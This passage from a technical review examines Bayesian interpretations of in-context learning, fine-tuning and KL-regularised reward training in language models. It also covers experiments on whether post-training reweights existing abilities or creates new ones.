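Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the correct source, $p_+$ is the probability that source gives to its own examples, and $\rho_-$ and $p_-$ are the corresponding values for the alternatives. $K$ measures how much evidence each example provides. Changing the prior moves the curve left or right, so the model needs fewer or more examples. Changing the model's knowledge of the source changes $p_+$, the level at which the curve flattens.

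Small transformers trained on sequences from five hidden Markov models were then fine-tuned on one of the five. With enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that source. Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, but heavier fine-tuning also lowered $p_+$ for the other sources. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed $p_+$ for every source and lowered it even for the preferred one.

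The fits for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that instruction tuning mainly lowered the prior of the behaviours it was meant to discourage, because their posterior still rose close to one after enough examples. But curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the language models about equally well. The fitted $\rho_+$ therefore usefully describes how many examples a model needs, but it is only weak evidence that the model has a prior over sources.

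Fine-tuning can also damage the update rule. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer with linear attention, motivated by reports that fine-tuning on one task can improve answers without examples while weakening in-context learning. A prior concentrated on the new task would have a similar effect on short prompts, but longer prompts help to distinguish the two explanations. After enough examples, the model should recover its old performance if the rule is intact and the prior on the old tasks is small but nonzero, whereas it may never recover if the rule is damaged.

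### Do prompting and fine-tuning have the same target?

Fan argues that in-context learning and fine-tuning are two approximations to the same Bayesian predictor. Given some examples and a new input, the ideal in-context answer is the posterior predictive. Fine-tuning with log loss finds the weights whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the training answers. Fan calls this a projection. If the training answers are samples from the posterior predictive, the fine-tuned model also approximates the posterior predictive.

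The argument depends on that condition, which ordinary fine-tuning data may not meet. In the earlier example, a prompt of eight heads and two tails gives the uniform-prior predictor a forecast of 0.75. A model that outputs one fixed probability forecasts 0.80 if it is fine-tuned to minimum loss on the same ten flips. Fine-tuning it instead on samples from the prompted predictor's next-flip forecast would give 0.75. Even then, adding ten more heads to the prompt would raise the prompted predictor's forecast to 0.86 and leave the fixed one unchanged. With unlimited data from one coin, all these methods converge on its true bias, so their agreement in that case is weak evidence that they have the same target.

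**Training on rewards.** Fan extends the argument to reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. The model's output distribution $\pi$ should earn a high average reward $r$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With the divergence in nats and a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, setting the derivative to zero gives $r(y) - \beta\bigl(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\bigr) - \lambda = 0$. The solution is

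$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. The best policy gives the correct answer 3% of the time for $\beta = 1$, 60% for $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.5% for $\beta = 0.1$. Fine-tuning on the reference model's own samples, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, has the same target.

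This posterior is over outputs, not sources. If the reference model is a mixture of sources, reward training changes both the prior over sources and the sources themselves, even in the ideal case. For example, suppose $e^{r/\beta}$ is 4 for heads and 1 for tails. For a single flip from the two-coin mixture, the probability of the heads-heavy coin rises from 0.50 to 0.68. That coin's chance of heads also rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and the other coin's from 0.20 to 0.50.

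Fan tested parts of this account on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters. The first experiment used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which different methods changed the weights of the last two layers. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, had a similarity of 1.000 in all three runs when the training samples stayed close to the reference model. Without that constraint, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36.

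PPO and GRPO use the same reward for each sampled answer, so close agreement between them is unsurprising whether or not the Bayesian account is right. Comparing GRPO with reward-weighted fine-tuning is more relevant, because the two have the same target under the theory. Their similarity was only 0.11 to 0.20 under the favourable conditions. This doesn't refute the theory, since two methods can reach the same target in different ways, but it doesn't support the claim that they learn in the same way.

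In a second experiment, reinforcement learning had almost no training signal, because in 99.2% of groups of answers to the same problem, every answer earned the same reward. Turning off the model's extended reasoning and doubling the limit on answer length to 2,048 tokens lowered that share to 60%. Fan presents the failure as a case of too little overlap between the sampled answers and the rewarded ones. A simpler description is that the model reached the length limit before finishing its answers, since the grader could read only 0.6% of the original ones.

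The last experiment compared accuracy on 256 mathematics problems.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Short warm-up only | 91 |
| GRPO | 97 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 100 |
| Reward-weighted distillation from prompts with context | 106 |

The 95% interval for the last method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference in accuracy. Even similar accuracy would be weak evidence that the two methods share a target, since models with very different output distributions can solve the same number of problems. None of the three experiments ran the direct test, which is to prompt a model with some examples, fine-tune a copy on the same examples, and compare their probabilities on new inputs.

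Fan also discusses a case where prompting and fine-tuning conflict. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, found that examples in the prompt often made its answers worse. Fan attributes this to training on prompts without examples, which left the model unfamiliar with prompts that had them. If so, fine-tuning had not given the model the posterior predictive for those prompts.

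Fan's claim covers the objectives and the form of the training updates, but not the algorithms. Fine-tuning changes weights over many gradient steps, whereas a prompt changes activations in a single pass. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tracked the paths that a model's internal representations follow as it reads. These paths became straighter as context accumulated in natural text and grid tasks, but not consistently in few-shot prompts, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of prompts.

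### Telling reweighting from adding

Whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or adds a new one is difficult to define for a language model, because the model gives almost every sequence of tokens some positive probability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples and search. From the formula for reward training, the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ become

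$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

An answer that the original model gives once in 1,000 attempts can become the most common one if its reward is one unit higher than that of the others and $\beta$ is below about 0.145. Reweighting alone can therefore raise a benchmark score by a large amount.

Li and Liu propose sampling the original model many times as a test. With 3,000 samples, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing. An answer that needs twenty steps, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$ and will never appear in practice. If training makes such answers common, it has done more than reweight answers that ordinary sampling could reach, perhaps by rewarding intermediate steps or using search. The test works poorly for answers that are easy to guess,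 because random guessing will soon produce the right letter on a four-option question.

A second approach measures how much information the model takes from the fine-tuning data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_{i} - L_{\text{final}}\bigr]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. On random labels the expected value is zero, because nothing the model learns helps with new ones.

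A Bayesian predictor needs only about ten bits to identify one of 1,000 known sources, but thousands to learn a new Markov chain on 64 symbols. A large improvement from a few bits suggests that the predictor is reweighting sources it already knows. One example can be enough if it rules out every source but one. Donoway and colleagues support the measure here with theory and toy models only. They also warn that it depends on the training algorithm and that learning the required answer format can produce a fast early gain unrelated to ability.

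Two studies of language models found patterns that reweighting would explain. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned the identifier codes of medical terms faster when they had partial knowledge of them before fine-tuning. The proposed explanation, that training moved probability from implausible codes to the right one, is still somewhat speculative. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning helped most on tasks where a model's preference for common outputs had caused errors. After fine-tuning on a counting task, the preference for common tokens was gone and accuracy depended on sequence length, as expected if the model could already count. Fine-tuning also helped somewhat on tasks where the prior should matter little, so it did more than remove a bias.

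The Bayesian account suggests comparing the original and fine-tuned models with long prompts:

| Change made by fine-tuning | Original model, many examples of the new task | Fine-tuned model, many examples of an old task |
|---|---|---|
| New prior, same sources | Reaches the fine-tuned model's performance | Recovers, but may need more examples |
| New source added | Levels off below the fine-tuned model | Recovers if the old source is still there |
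| Damaged update rule | Not informative | Levels off below the original model |

These patterns are clearest for an exact predictor with unlimited context. If each example adds two bits of evidence, a source with a prior of $2^{-20}$ needs about ten examples to reach even odds, while one with a prior of $2^{-1000}$ needs 500. If only 100 examples fit in the context, the second source can't be told apart from one missing from the prior. The original model may also do poorly because it handles long prompts badly, so researchers should first check that it can learn familiar tasks from prompts of the same length.
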